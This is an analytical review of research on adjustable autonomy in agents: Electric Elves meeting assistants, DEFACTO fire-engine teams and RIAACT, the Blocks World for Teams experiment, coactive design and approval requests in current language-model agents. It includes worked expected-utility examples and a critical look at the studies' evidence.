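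The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because somebody was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 meetings over the same seven months, with only a quarter rescheduled, so the papers may have counted meetings differently. In both papers, Friday made many changes alone, but people still made a substantial number by hand.

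Group members sent each other very few emails about being late, because the Fridays sent that information for them. Members also used a web page showing everyone's location instead of searching for people. This suggests that the system was useful, although the group did not measure how much time it saved.

None of the four earlier failures happened again, which Scerri and colleagues consider the strongest evidence for the new method. They write that Friday still made mistakes, but typically minor ones, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. They add that it is hard to say whether a decision was the best possible, because users' feedback is subjective.

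The record supports the claim that the new system was good enough for this group to keep using, but it is weaker evidence of how rare serious mistakes had become. An assistant that averaged one such mistake per 700 meetings would have a 37% chance of getting through 700 meetings without any. Meetings like the one with the division director are also uncommon, so Friday had few opportunities to repeat that mistake.

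It is even harder to say how much of the improvement came from flexible transfers of control, because the redesign changed several things at once. The group also compared the new system only with its own earlier experience, not with a similar office using the old system.

Friday had once delayed a meeting almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues credit planning with preventing a repeat, since one long delay has a higher expected utility than many short ones. Planning does have that advantage, but the ban on a fourth delay would have been enough. Counting the harm of a wrong cancellation could by itself explain why Friday now asked before cancelling a meeting like the director's. The cancelled research meeting is the best evidence for flexible transfers.

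The users' own rules are another possible explanation, because forbidding Friday to act alone in a risky situation prevents some errors whatever method the planner uses. The users, who included the designers, also understood what Friday could and could not do and were more patient with it than most office workers would be, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of how an ordinary office would have received it.

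### Faults that remained

Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided that they were late and delayed the meeting. Their colleagues benefited, but the users were adapting to Friday's mistakes, or to mistakes they expected. Their early arrival also made the results look better, because Friday had fewer difficult decisions to make.

Friday had only coarse information about its users. Someone reading a printed paper at a desk may not touch the keyboard for half an hour, and an assistant that relies on computer activity cannot distinguish that person from someone who has left. The delay MDP allowed for users moving around, but it assumed that its current record of a user's location was correct. If the record was wrong, Friday could delay a meeting for a user who was about to walk down the corridor to it.

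The planner could also change its behaviour abruptly. When Scerri and colleagues varied the average reply time, the number of states in which Friday asked stayed fairly flat, dropped steeply within a narrow range, and then levelled off again. Where the drop occurred depended on how heavily the planner penalised asking. A small change in circumstances could therefore make Friday act alone where it had asked before, and a user who didn't know the estimates would have had no warning.

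The planner's reward function also had no term for two concerns. Users felt they had less privacy when their agents tracked them and posted their locations on the web, and some worried about the credit card numbers that Friday used to order lunch.

### Planning without knowing the state

Members of the same research group later used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. The agent receives observations that may be wrong, and its model includes how often each kind of error occurs. It keeps a belief, a probability for every possible state, and uses it to choose actions.

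Suppose Friday thinks there is an 80% chance that its user is at the desk. It then sees no computer activity for five minutes. This happens 30% of the time when the user is at the desk, for instance because the user is reading, and always when the user is away. The new probability that the user is at the desk is

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.55.

An assistant that treats an idle keyboard as proof of absence would put this probability at zero and might postpone the meeting. At 55%, asking or waiting for another observation may be better.

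*Towards efficient planning for real world partially observable domains* (Varakantham, 2007) argues that earlier MDP-based assistants, including Friday, ignored this kind of uncertainty. Their designers had to accept worse decisions or make unrealistic assumptions about what the assistants could observe.

His main example is an assistant that helps a group finish a set of tasks by a deadline, such as the parts of a research paper. At each step, the assistant can wait, ask a user about progress, or give the task to somebody else. In a small version, progress has five levels from 0% to 100%, and the assistant checks it five times before the deadline. Its observation may be one level too high, so a task that looks half finished may be only a quarter done. The assistant also has to allow for people who do most of their work just before the deadline, because if it reassigns a task as soon as progress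 looks slow, it may take work away from somebody who would have finished in time.

POMDPs take more computation than MDPs. An MDP planner must choose one action for each state, but a POMDP planner must choose an action for every possible belief, and even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. Planners can group beliefs that call for the same course of action, but finding the best policy still becomes extremely slow as the problem grows.

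Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005), in *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, reduced this work by planning only for beliefs the assistant could come to hold. If a task starts at 0% and can advance by at most one level between checks, it can't be more than a quarter done at the next check. The planner therefore doesn't have to work out what the assistant should do at that check if it believes the task is nearly finished.

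Varakantham and colleagues' methods first leave out states that are impossible at a given time. They then calculate the highest probability that the assistant could ever assign to each remaining state, and ignore any belief that assigns a higher one. The resulting policy is no worse for the beliefs that can occur. When Varakantham and colleagues added these methods to two of the fastest exact planning programs, the programs ran at least ten times faster. This speedup does not show that an assistant with a POMDP would have served the office better than Friday did.

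The task assistant in Varakantham's example also asks for a different reason, which is to learn exactly how far the work has got. The assistant still decides whether to reassign the work, so asking does not transfer control, whereas the user's reply to Friday settled whether the meeting would go ahead, wait or start without the user. If the user doesn't answer, the task assistant can act at once, though on a less certain belief.

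## Simulated disaster response: one commander and many fire engines

Friday served one user and planned for one decision at a time. In an emergency, one person may have to direct many agents while dozens of decisions are pending. In *The Future of Disaster Response*, Schurr, Marecki and colleagues asked whether transfer-of-control strategies would help there too. In 2005 they compared several in DEFACTO, a prototype in which a team of simulated fire engines fights fires in a city and a human incident commander can tell them where to go.

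The group, mostly at the University of Southern California, had in mind a disaster in which a shoulder-fired missile brings down an airliner approaching Los Angeles International Airport and the crash starts fires in several places at once. They also wanted to improve on the way the city's fire department trained its commanders. Schurr, Marecki and colleagues had watched this training and described it in *The DEFACTO System* (2005). A projector showed the disaster on a screen while the commander sat at a desk and dictated to an assistant. Other firefighters had to leave their normal duties to act out the scenario by radio from the back of the room.

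### Four ways to assign the engines

Each simulation starts with several buildings on fire, and the fires spread to neighbouring buildings unless the engines contain them quickly. The decision is which engine to send to which fire, and success is measured by the number of buildings saved. Because fires cannot be postponed, the strategies include no coordination changes like Friday's 15-minute delays.

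Each engine has a proxy, a program that represents it in the team. The proxies divide the work by passing tokens. Each token stands for a task and carries a threshold, the minimum capability an engine needs to take on that task. If an engine meets the threshold and has room for the task, its proxy keeps the token. Otherwise, the proxy passes the token to another proxy.

The proxies can also transfer a decision to the commander, who sees a map and a list of tasks that need an engine. Schurr and colleagues compared four strategies.

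| Strategy | Who assigns engines to fires |
|---|---|
| Aₜ | The team of proxies makes every assignment |
| H | The commander makes every assignment |
| AH | Each proxy acts for its own engine, and gives the commander any task that its engine cannot do at once |
| AₜH | The whole team tries first, and gives the commander any task that no engine takes |

Suppose a fire breaks out beside an engine that is already busy, while another engine is idle two streets away. Under AH, the busy engine's proxy refers the fire to the commander. Under AₜH, the token goes round the team first and the idle engine takes it, so the commander doesn't have to deal with the fire. Aₜ and AₜH are team-level strategies, in which the team as a whole holds the decision.

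Aₜ and H are one-shot transfers. AH and AₜH are sequences, but both end with the commander holding the decision. The team does not take a decision back from a slow commander in any of the four strategies, though that step had stopped the endless waits in the office.

### A limit on how many engines one person can direct

To predict which strategy would do best, Schurr and colleagues adapted the original strategy model to many tasks and many identical agents. They assumed that each engine completes one task in each time step, and that the team loses one point per step for every unfinished task. In slightly simplified notation, with n engines, F tasks, T steps and a decision quality of q, letting the team decide is worth

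EU(Aₜ) = Σ(t = 1 to T) [nq − (F − nt)].

The commander differs from the proxies in three ways. The commander's decisions have a higher quality, Q. They start later, at step s. And the commander can direct only k of the n engines, because one person cannot keep track of them all. As the team grows, k rises towards an upper limit but never exceeds it. The value of leaving everything to the commander is then

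EU(H) = Σ(t = s to T) [kQ − (F − k(t − s))] − F(s − 1),

where the last term is the loss while the fires wait for the commander's first decision.

This example uses invented figures to show the effect of the limit. Suppose there are 100 tasks and 10 steps, the commander starts at the second step, and each decision is worth 15 if the commander makes it and 5 if a proxy does. If nobody did anything, the team would lose 1,000 points. Each engine the team directs improves that score by 105 points, and each engine the commander directs improves it by 171. Under AₜH, the engines also work by themselves during the first step, which adds 15 points per engine. The table shows the improvement over doing nothing.

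| Engines | Engines the commander can direct | Aₜ | H | AₜH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 420 | 513 | 573 |
| 6 | 4 | 630 | 684 | 774 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,050 | 855 | 1,005 |

With four or six engines, the commander's better judgement outweighs the loss from idle engines. With ten, half the engines have no orders, and the team does best alone. In this example, H is better than Aₜ only when the commander can direct more than about 61% of the engines.

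Schurr and colleagues plotted the model's predictions for four kinds of commander, with good or poor judgement and a high or low limit on the number of engines. Better judgement made the strategies with a commander improve faster as a small team grew, and a higher limit kept them improving for longer. With good judgement and a high limit, which the researchers expected real commanders to have, the curves for these strategies eventually flattened and met the curve for Aₜ. But an extra engine never made a commander's team worse in the model, because k does not fall as the team grows and Q stays the same.

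### Three volunteers, nine hours each

Three volunteers played the commander. Each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, three for each combination of strategy (H, AH or AₜH) and team size (4, 6 or 10 engines). Including two hours of practice beforehand, each volunteer spent about nine hours on the experiment. Every run began with the same fires and the same damage. Schurr and colleagues compared the results with those of Aₜ, which needs no commander.

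With four engines, the strategies that involved a person did better than Aₜ, which saved about 50 buildings. AₜH also did better than H for all three volunteers. With ten engines, Aₜ did better than every other strategy for two of the three volunteers. Schurr and colleagues saw their result as a correction to an earlier study of teams of robots, agents and people, which had concluded that human involvement always helped.

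They were more surprised that two of the volunteers saved fewer buildings under both AH and AₜH when the team grew from four engines to six. Results improved again with ten engines, and no strategy was best throughout. The team without a commander improved with every addition, so the drop did not come just from the extra engines getting in each other's way.

The evidence is thin. Each figure is an average of three runs by one person, and neither paper reports a statistical test. By comparison, Goodrich, Crandall and others had 80 participants in four experiments on managing robot teams. Three volunteers are too few to show how common the drop at six engines would be, or whether the number six matters. Every run started from the same fires, so the volunteers could learn the scenario, and the order in which they tried the strategies may have affected the results. The papers do not describe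 the volunteers as firefighters, and a trained incident commander might have directed ten engines without difficulty.

What three people can establish is that human involvement does not always help, since one clear counterexample is enough for that.

### Why six engines were harder than four

Schurr and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in the volunteers' orders. The table shows how many times in total each volunteer assigned an engine to a fire, with teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines in that order.

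| Volunteer | H | AH | AₜH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91, 92, 154 | 118, 128, 132 | 104, 83, 64 |
| 2 | 138, 129, 180 | 146, 144, 72 | 109, 120, 38 |
| 3 | 117, 132, 152 | 133, 136, 97 | 116, 58, 57 |

The researchers first estimated how many engines each volunteer was effectively using by dividing the volunteer's orders by the number of orders per engine under Aₜ. The estimate was about the same with six engines as with four, so it could not explain a sharp fall in buildings saved. They then checked the total number of orders the volunteers had given and concluded that it had not fallen.

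Both checks depend on the number of orders, so they count as one. The conclusion also does not fit every row of the table. Under AₜH, the third volunteer, one of the two people whose results got worse, gave 116 orders with four engines and 58 with six. Giving fewer orders may well have contributed to that volunteer's worse results.

Schurr and colleagues' own explanation is the quality of the orders. In the simulation, several engines are more likely than one to put out a fire, and they do it sooner. With six engines, the volunteers sent fewer to each fire under AH and AₜH than they had with four, perhaps because they were trying to deal with every fire on the list. The papers do not test why they did this.

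The table also supports the idea that there is a limit to how many engines one person can direct. Under H, where the commander had to assign every engine, increasing the number of engines by 150%, from four to ten, increased the number of orders by only 30% to 69%. Under AₜH, the volunteers gave 38% to 65% fewer orders with ten engines than with four, so the strategy reduced their workload in a large team. They gave more orders under AH than under AₜH in all nine comparisons. This may help explain why AH sometimes saved more buildings, which Schurr and colleagues had not expected. If a volunteer had good judgement, the team could benefit more from it when the volunteer was consulted more often.

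### Choosing a strategy for a particular commander

Schurr and colleagues concluded that a team needs several strategies and a way to choose among them. They suggest measuring the commander's judgement by trying H with a small team, say four engines, and comparing the result with Aₜ. The better the commander does, the larger the team can be before involving them stops making sense.

The drop at six engines is a problem for this proposal. If the quality of a person's orders changes with team size, a test with four engines may not show how well that person would command six. The test would have to cover the team sizes that matter, and there is no time for that once a real fire has started.

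Each run of the experiment also used one fixed strategy from beginning to end, so the team never switched strategies when the commander became overloaded. The results are a reason to want flexible strategies, but they do not show that a program can pick the right one. With ten engines, a one-shot rule that left everything to the team worked best for two of the three volunteers.

The commander also had less information than DEFACTO could provide. Besides the map, the system had a three-dimensional view in which the user could move around the city at street level, but Schurr and colleagues switched it off for these runs so that navigating skill would not affect the results. In separate tests, 20 people who knew the university campus took an average of 29.3 seconds to find a particular building on the map and 17.1 seconds in the three-dimensional view. The same people also assigned engines to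 two burning buildings using only the map, and 90% changed their assignment after seeing the scene in three dimensions. This suggests the view gave them information they considered important, though it does not show that their second choice was better, and some people may revise a decision just because they are asked to look again.

By June 2007 the Los Angeles County Fire Department was using DEFACTO to help train recruits, according to Campus Technology's *USC Computer Science Grad Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007). This is not evidence for any of the four strategies, because the system was used for training, and a team that saves more buildings by ignoring its commander teaches the commander very little.

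### When the team thinks the commander is wrong

DEFACTO's four strategies, like those in the original model, stop once somebody has decided. The office planner assumed that any reply from the user was correct, which is reasonable when the question is whether the user will come to a meeting. But a fire commander sees the whole city without knowing the latest situation at every engine, so an order that looks sensible on the map may be a bad one.

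In *RIAACT* (2008), Schurr, Marecki and Tambe proposed a way for the team to question a decision after somebody has made it. They argued from the DEFACTO results that a team should neither accept nor reject human input blindly. The name stands for "Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time", where an inconsistency is a disagreement between the agents and the person about a decision that one of them has made.

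The model has seven states for each decision:

| State | Situation |
|---|---|
| Aa | The agents have control and have not decided |
| Ha | The person has control and has not decided |
| Adc | The agents have decided and the person agrees |
| Adi | The agents have decided and the person disagrees |
| Hdc | The person has decided and the agents have no objection |
| Hdi | The person has decided and the agents expect the decision to do substantial harm |
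| Finish | The team has carried out the decision |

Whoever has control can decide or transfer control to the other side. The team can then carry out a decision at once or try to resolve any disagreement about it, which leads from Adi to Adc or from Hdi to Hdc. The team gets a reward only if it reaches Finish before the deadline.

Once the commander has decided, the agents object only if they expect a substantial loss. If they don't have enough information to judge, they treat the decision as consistent and carry it out.

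The model does not specify how the agents and the commander settle their disagreement. The agents might show the commander a blocked road, or ask for confirmation. The planner needs only estimates of how long a resolution will take and how much it would improve the result.

### Whether there is time to argue

With a fire spreading, the main question is whether the team can resolve a disagreement before the deadline. A planner that divides time into steps, as Friday's did, has to compromise between precision and the number of states. If it plans for the last 20 seconds in one-second steps, seven states become 140, but it cannot distinguish 3.6 seconds from 3.9. Steps of a tenth of a second make that distinction possible but increase the number of states to 1,400 for a single decision.

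RIAACT uses a time-dependent Markov decision process, which treats time as continuous and gives each action a probability distribution for how long it takes. For each action in a state, the planner computes a curve showing the action's expected utility for any amount of time left. The best action at any moment is the one with the highest curve, and the team should change its behaviour when another curve crosses above it.

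Schurr and colleagues worked out a policy for a small test problem. A decision by the agents earned a reward of 6 if the person agreed and 5 if not. A decision by the person earned 7.5 if the agents agreed and 6 if not. (The paper prints the 7.5 and 6 the other way round, presumably by mistake, since there would then be nothing to gain by resolving a disagreement with the person.) The person took about 3 seconds to decide and the agents took half a second. Resolving a disagreement took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

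In the resulting policy, the agents hand the decision to the person unless fewer than 3.9 seconds remain. A person who has control should decide if more than 3.6 seconds remain, and otherwise give the decision to the agents, who decide faster but worse on average. If the agents have decided and the person disagrees, the team should try to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

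The 14.8-second figure comes from comparing two options. Carrying out the disputed decision at once is worth 5. Resolving the dispute first is worth 6 if there is enough time and nothing if the deadline passes, so it is better only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6, or 83%. A resolution takes less than 14 seconds about 84% of the time, and carrying out the decision adds roughly half a second, for a total close to 14.8 seconds.

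The team also has to keep six engines from raising the same objection. Schurr and colleagues treat the policy as a joint plan, using the same idea of joint commitment as STEAM. An agent that detects a disagreement commits the whole team to resolving it, so the others do not start their own arguments. When an agent finds that the dispute is over or that the team cannot settle it, it tells the others. This approach takes far less computation than planning every agent's choices together in one large decision process.

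### Breaking off an action

In the 2008 model, the team can choose a new action only when the current one ends. Once the team has started to resolve a disagreement, or the person has started to decide, that action has to continue, even if the deadline is about to pass. The model therefore has no equivalent of e(5)A, in which Friday took control back after five minutes of silence.

*Improving Adjustable Autonomy Strategies for Time-Critical Domains* (2009), by the same three researchers, removes this restriction by letting the team interrupt an action at any moment. The test problem shows why this is useful. Suppose the agents have decided, the person disagrees, and 11 seconds remain. Without interruption, the team has about a 62% chance of resolving the dispute and acting in time. Trying to resolve it is therefore worth 3.7, while carrying out the disputed decision is worth 5, so the team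 should carry out the decision.

Now suppose the team can argue for up to nine seconds and then, if it hasn't agreed, carry out the original decision in the two seconds left. Half the time it reaches agreement and gets 6. The other half it falls back on the disputed decision, which it has a 98% chance of completing before the deadline. The attempt is now worth about 5.45, which makes trying to resolve the dispute the better choice. As in eA, the ability to stop makes the attempt worthwhile, because the team can still carry out the original decision if it fails to agree.

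### Tests with a simulated commander

Schurr and colleagues tested the 2008 version of RIAACT in DEFACTO with six fire-engine agents and a simulated commander, averaging the results over 50 runs. They compared it with always accepting the commander's order and with always rejecting it. The commander had already given an order that the agents had found inconsistent, and the fires would get out of control in 8.7 seconds. The agents' objection was worth acting on half the time.

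RIAACT saved more buildings than either rule for all five tested distributions of resolution time. Its advantage shrank as resolutions took longer, because the team was less likely to finish in time. When resolutions averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, the difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.016).

That last result is puzzling if the comparison was with always accepting. Such a resolution has only about a 5% chance of finishing within 8.7 seconds, and the team could not stop it early in the 2008 model. By the planner's logic, the team should have carried out the order immediately, as it would under the rule of always accepting.

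RIAACT could do worse than always accepting the commander's order if the agents' objections were rarely worth raising and the planner did not account for this. If nine out of ten objections are mistaken, a dispute usually ends with the commander's original order, and the fires have spread in the meantime. The agents therefore need good estimates of how often they are right when they disagree and how long a dispute takes.

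The simulated commander allowed the experimenters to repeat each test 50 times, which would have exhausted a volunteer. But its response times were drawn from distributions they had chosen, and it did not lose patience. A real commander who has just dealt with four mistaken objections may dismiss the fifth without reading it, or may accept a wrong one to save time. The commander might also start to give worse orders, as two of the volunteers apparently did when they had six engines to direct. The tests are good evidence that the planner works as intended when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how people react to a team that raises objections.

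### Many aircraft and a few operators

DEFACTO had a single commander, so the team always knew whom to ask. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, had already considered many unmanned aircraft with a few human operators. In that setting, any of several people might be able to make a decision, no aircraft or operator has an overview of the whole team, and events continue while the decision is pending.

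Their design makes each piece of coordination work, such as deciding which aircraft should take on a task, a separate role. Many systems build this work into the rules that agents follow, so nobody can hand it to a person. Making it a separate role lets the system consider whether human input would help with that particular decision.

A mobile agent, a program that can move from one computer to another, then takes charge of the decision. It carries a transfer-of-control strategy and moves among the people in the group who might decide. If they are too slow, it can make the decision itself, so an operator who is busy with another aircraft does not hold up the team. Scerri and colleagues describe their results with this design as initial.

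## The Blocks World for Teams experiment and the objection to handing over whole decisions

The designs described so far all give each decision to one party at a time and focus mainly on when to transfer it. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), a group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and Delft University of Technology, object to this starting point. They argue that people and agents on a joint task depend on each other throughout, whoever has control. If so, better-timed transfers would solve only part of the problem.

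### Tasks that nobody does alone

Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues (2012), in *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork*, trace the mistake to function allocation, which divides a system's tasks between people and machines according to who does each one better. Its best-known tool is a list of human and machine strengths that Paul Fitts and others published in 1951. Adjustable autonomy lets the division change during the work, but the group argues that it has the same flaw because it still assigns each task by judging who could do it independently. Automating a task also changes the work that remains. Bradshaw and colleagues compare this to having a five-year-old help with the dishes, where the adult washes less but has to watch the child.

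Johnson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how far an agent can do a task without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. Function allocation deals with self-sufficiency, and adjustable autonomy deals with self-directedness. They add a third quality, support for interdependence, which is an agent's ability to help others and use their help.

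Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, apply the argument to a well-known scale of ten levels of autonomy, which Sheridan and Verplank introduced in a 1978 study of underwater robots. They object that the scale presents teamwork as a sequence of separate steps. At one level, the computer chooses an action and tells the person in time to stop it. The person must therefore monitor the computer while it works and have a way to stop it, but the scale includes no stop function.

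The group also separates hard dependencies, without which a task cannot proceed, from soft ones, which only make it go better, such as the message "I'm running late". In the first Electric Elves, an absent user's Friday could have sent a similar message while it waited, saying that it had asked the user at 2:55, had no answer yet, and had last located the user in another building. The user's colleagues could then have stayed at their desks or started without the user, and control of the decision would not have been transferred.

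The invented figures from the first meeting example can illustrate how much a progress message might help. With a 50% chance of a reply, asking and waiting without limit was worth −3.5, against 1 for acting alone. If a progress message reduces the loss of the colleagues' time from 15 to 5, asking is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−6) = 1.5 and becomes the better one-shot choice. If the message also reduces the loss from waiting from 3 to 1 in the plan where Friday decides for itself after five minutes, that plan's value rises from 3 to 4. This is still higher than 1.5, so the time limit remains useful even with the message.

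### A game with nine rooms

The group tested its ideas in Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order. Players cannot see each other and can see only the blocks in the room they are in. A player can finish the game without coordinating with anyone, but two players who don't communicate may search the same room or fetch the same colour.

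In a pilot study, Johnson and colleagues had twelve people play in teams of two to eight, with no software agents, and let them talk freely. Typically, about 60% of what they said was information the task did not strictly require, such as where they had seen a colour or that they had just picked up a block. Players mostly talked about what was in the rooms and who should do what when the order of colours was simple, and mostly reported progress when it was more complex.

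This fits the idea that people manage a joint task by dividing it up and keeping each other informed. The pilot doesn't show how much the talk helped, because no team had to play in silence. The group considers the pilot too early for firm conclusions.

### Four levels of autonomy

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports the main experiment, which paired each of 24 students at Delft, aged 19 to 39, with a software agent. The student moved one figure around the rooms and gave commands to the agent, which controlled another. Each student played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

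| Treatment | What the player tells the agent to do | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single steps, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Longer actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour, or deliver one | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, which block to fetch and when to deliver it |

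The agent remembered everything it had seen and carried out every command without error, so trusting it too much could not cause the players problems. But it reported only that it had finished a command, not where it was, what it had found or what it was carrying, because the researchers had deliberately left out any other support for interdependence.

The researchers expected a more autonomous agent to be easier to manage but more opaque, meaning that the player would find it harder to tell what the agent was doing and what it would do next. They predicted that the opacity would at some point outweigh the saved effort, so the highest level of autonomy would not give the best team performance.

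The players' rankings supported the first two predictions. At each higher level, players found the agent less demanding and were less aware of what it was doing. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance. Players also clearly preferred treatment 3. Fifteen of the 24 thought their team had performed best under it, and only four chose treatment 4. The reasons players gave for preferring treatment 3 included the agent's predictability and "automatic, but still have control".

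The evidence on performance is much weaker. Average completion time improved as autonomy increased and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues point out that times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical mistake wasted perhaps 30 seconds. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation and the runs are independent, reliably detecting a 30-second difference would require more than 400 players.

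The paper also reports that 83% of the players (20 of 24) did not achieve their fastest time under treatment 4. This is weak evidence against treatment 4. If all four treatments were equally good, 75% of players would be expected to be fastest under one of the other three, and a result of 83% or more would occur about a quarter of the time.

The errors give a better idea of what went wrong. The player and the agent held blocks of the same colour almost only under treatment 4, and whenever they did, one of them was wasting effort. The agent also blocked the player from entering a room far more often under that treatment. Players lost ten blocks in all, five under treatment 4 and three under treatment 1, a difference too small to mean much. The paper reports no significance test for any of the errors.

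The researchers acknowledge that the duplicated colours were close to inevitable. The agent chose its own blocks only under treatment 4, and it had no way to tell the player which one it had chosen. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe the experiment again in a later workshop paper (*RT4T*) and count completion time among the measures that got worse at the highest level, although they give the same p-value of 0.20.

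### No handovers during a run

The experiment compares fixed levels of autonomy and does not test planned strategies. In the notation for strategies, treatment 4 is A for every decision and treatment 1 is e. Treatments 2 and 3 split the decisions between player and agent, but each decision stays with the same party for the whole run. The agent never takes a decision back from a slow player, and a player who is losing track under treatment 4 cannot switch to giving the commands of treatment 3.

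The closest thing to an unanswered question in this experiment was the time the agent spent idle, waiting for its next command, which fell sharply as autonomy increased. Yet the agent and the player entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every level of autonomy, so the team lost little when the agent stood still. An agent's idle time can therefore overstate the wait cost. Here, a planner that assumed a high wait cost would have taken decisions away from the player for no benefit.

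The experiment also cannot show that support for interdependence would have solved the problem, because no treatment included it. Players under treatment 4 lost both information about the agent and the ability to direct it, and either loss could explain why they liked the treatment less. A version of treatment 4 in which the agent announced each block it picked up would have separated the effects of the two losses. To compare the rival diagnoses, the group would also have needed to call players away at unpredictable times and let the agent take over after a delay in only some runs.

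The experiment challenges the use of a single number for the quality of an agent's decision. Fetching the red block may be a good choice for an agent working alone but useless if the player is already carrying a red block. A designer could lower the estimated quality to allow for such clashes, but this would only make the agent hand over more decisions, without leading it to mention the red block.

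### Designing for observation, prediction and direction

The group's alternative is coactive design, in which designers work out how team members depend on each other before deciding what to automate. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) name three requirements in *Coactive Design*. Observability means team members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge. Predictability means they can rely on each other's actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence each other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. All three apply in both directions, so the agent must also observe and anticipate the person.

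The method starts with a table of subtasks and the abilities each requires. For every ability, the designer records how well each team member could do the work alone and how much the others could help. Help may be essential, or it may make the work more reliable or just faster. The designer then chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what the members have to see, expect and control to provide that help.

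The group illustrates this with an earlier robot by Terrence Fong, which could avoid obstacles but could not always determine whether it could drive through one. It sent a person a picture and a yes-or-no question, and kept control of the rest of the journey. According to Johnson and colleagues, the robot made the decision itself if the person did not answer in time. So this robot, which they count as a forerunner of coactive design, used the strategy eA, but only for one small judgement, not the whole task.

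The researchers applied the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, and one task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then made the script run step by step and show each movement in advance, but if something was wrong, the operator could still only abandon the script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

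In five attempts at the hose task, the operator used 50 scripts, and half ran without any intervention. Eight scripts failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered every time. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen and the rest by controlling individual joints. Without the joint commands, three of the five attempts would have failed.

The team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. This is good evidence that the approach can produce a capable system, but weak evidence that the approach was why the team won, since the 26 teams also differed in their walking software, their operators and much else. Because the operator was at the controls throughout each attempt, the competition did not test what a robot should do when nobody answers.

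### Changing the dependence, and sharing the decision

This objection applies less to the strategy model than to a simple choice of who decides. A coordination change, such as postponing a meeting, leaves control where it is and directly changes how team members depend on each other. Scerri and colleagues also allow for larger changes, such as giving members different roles or having the team pursue its goal in a completely different way. In the block game, the player and the agent could divide the colours between them at the start so that they wouldn't both fetch the same one. They would still have to deliver the blocks in order, so each would need to know how far the other had got.

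The second Electric Elves also met some of the group's requirements. Members could look up each other's locations on a web page, and users could direct their Fridays by setting rules. Predictability was its weak point, and some users came early to meetings in case Friday delayed them.

In 2002, Scerri and colleagues listed several extensions that anticipate the objection. An agent could consider what other agents were likely to do. For example, if one Friday will probably delay a meeting, another can wait for the delay without disturbing its own user. An agent could also transfer part of a decision, carry out an action jointly with the user, or make a decision that the user could reverse.

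In a partial transfer, Friday might ask its user only how many minutes away they are, then decide by itself whether to delay the meeting or start it on time. The user can answer that question faster than "What should I do about the meeting?" and does not need to know how many people are waiting. Friday can still act if no answer comes.

The value of a reversible decision depends on how quickly the user can correct it. In the first meeting example, Friday's guess was right 70% of the time, a correct announcement was worth 10 and a wrong one −20. Suppose Friday announces its guess at once and tells its user, which costs 1 for the interruption. If the guess is wrong, there is a 50% chance that the user corrects it in time, which leaves a value of 8. The expected utility is

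0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−20)) − 1 = 4.2.

This is better than the 3 for asking first and deciding after five minutes. If no reply comes, this plan does harm only when the guess was wrong, while asking first always keeps the colleagues waiting. Asking first becomes better again if the chance of a timely correction falls below about 36%.

The office system did not include these extensions, which were proposed for future work. RIAACT later let a team dispute a decision before carrying it out, but it did not cover reversing one afterwards. There can be very little time to correct a decision about a meeting. If Friday wrongly cancels a meeting at three o'clock and its user objects at ten past, two of the colleagues may already be in other meetings.

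## Approval requests in language-model assistants

A language-model assistant can do much more with a calendar than Friday could. It can read the emails behind a meeting, write to the attendees and suggest a new time. Mirsky and colleagues' November 2026 report for multi-agent systems researchers uses a scenario in which such an assistant organises its user's week. A user who tells it to clear Thursday afternoon has stated the outcome, but not which meetings it may cancel without approval. Mirsky and colleagues want the assistant to choose between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and transferring control, while allowing for slow replies and actions already under way.

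Current products mostly use approval requests instead. A language model acts by producing a tool call, a structured instruction such as "cancel this event" that ordinary software carries out. The software can hold the call until a person approves it, so the software, not the model's capability, determines what happens if nobody answers.

### How current products ask

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Developers can build other assistants with the same software, and Anthropic tells them that work can stay paused indefinitely while a request is unanswered. This strategy is written e in the notation for strategies. A developer can have the software notify the user by email, or let the program shut down and resume when the reply arrives. Both options help when the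 user is slow to reply, but neither gives the decision to anyone else.

LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, also waits indefinitely by default. In LangChain's *Interrupts*, the developer marks a point where the program saves its state, returns a request to the software that started it, and stops. In one example, an assistant drafts an email to Alice about a meeting and asks the user for approval to send it. The user can approve, edit or cancel the email, and Alice hears nothing in the meantime. If the user approves it after the meeting has started, the example code still sends it because the code doesn't check the time.

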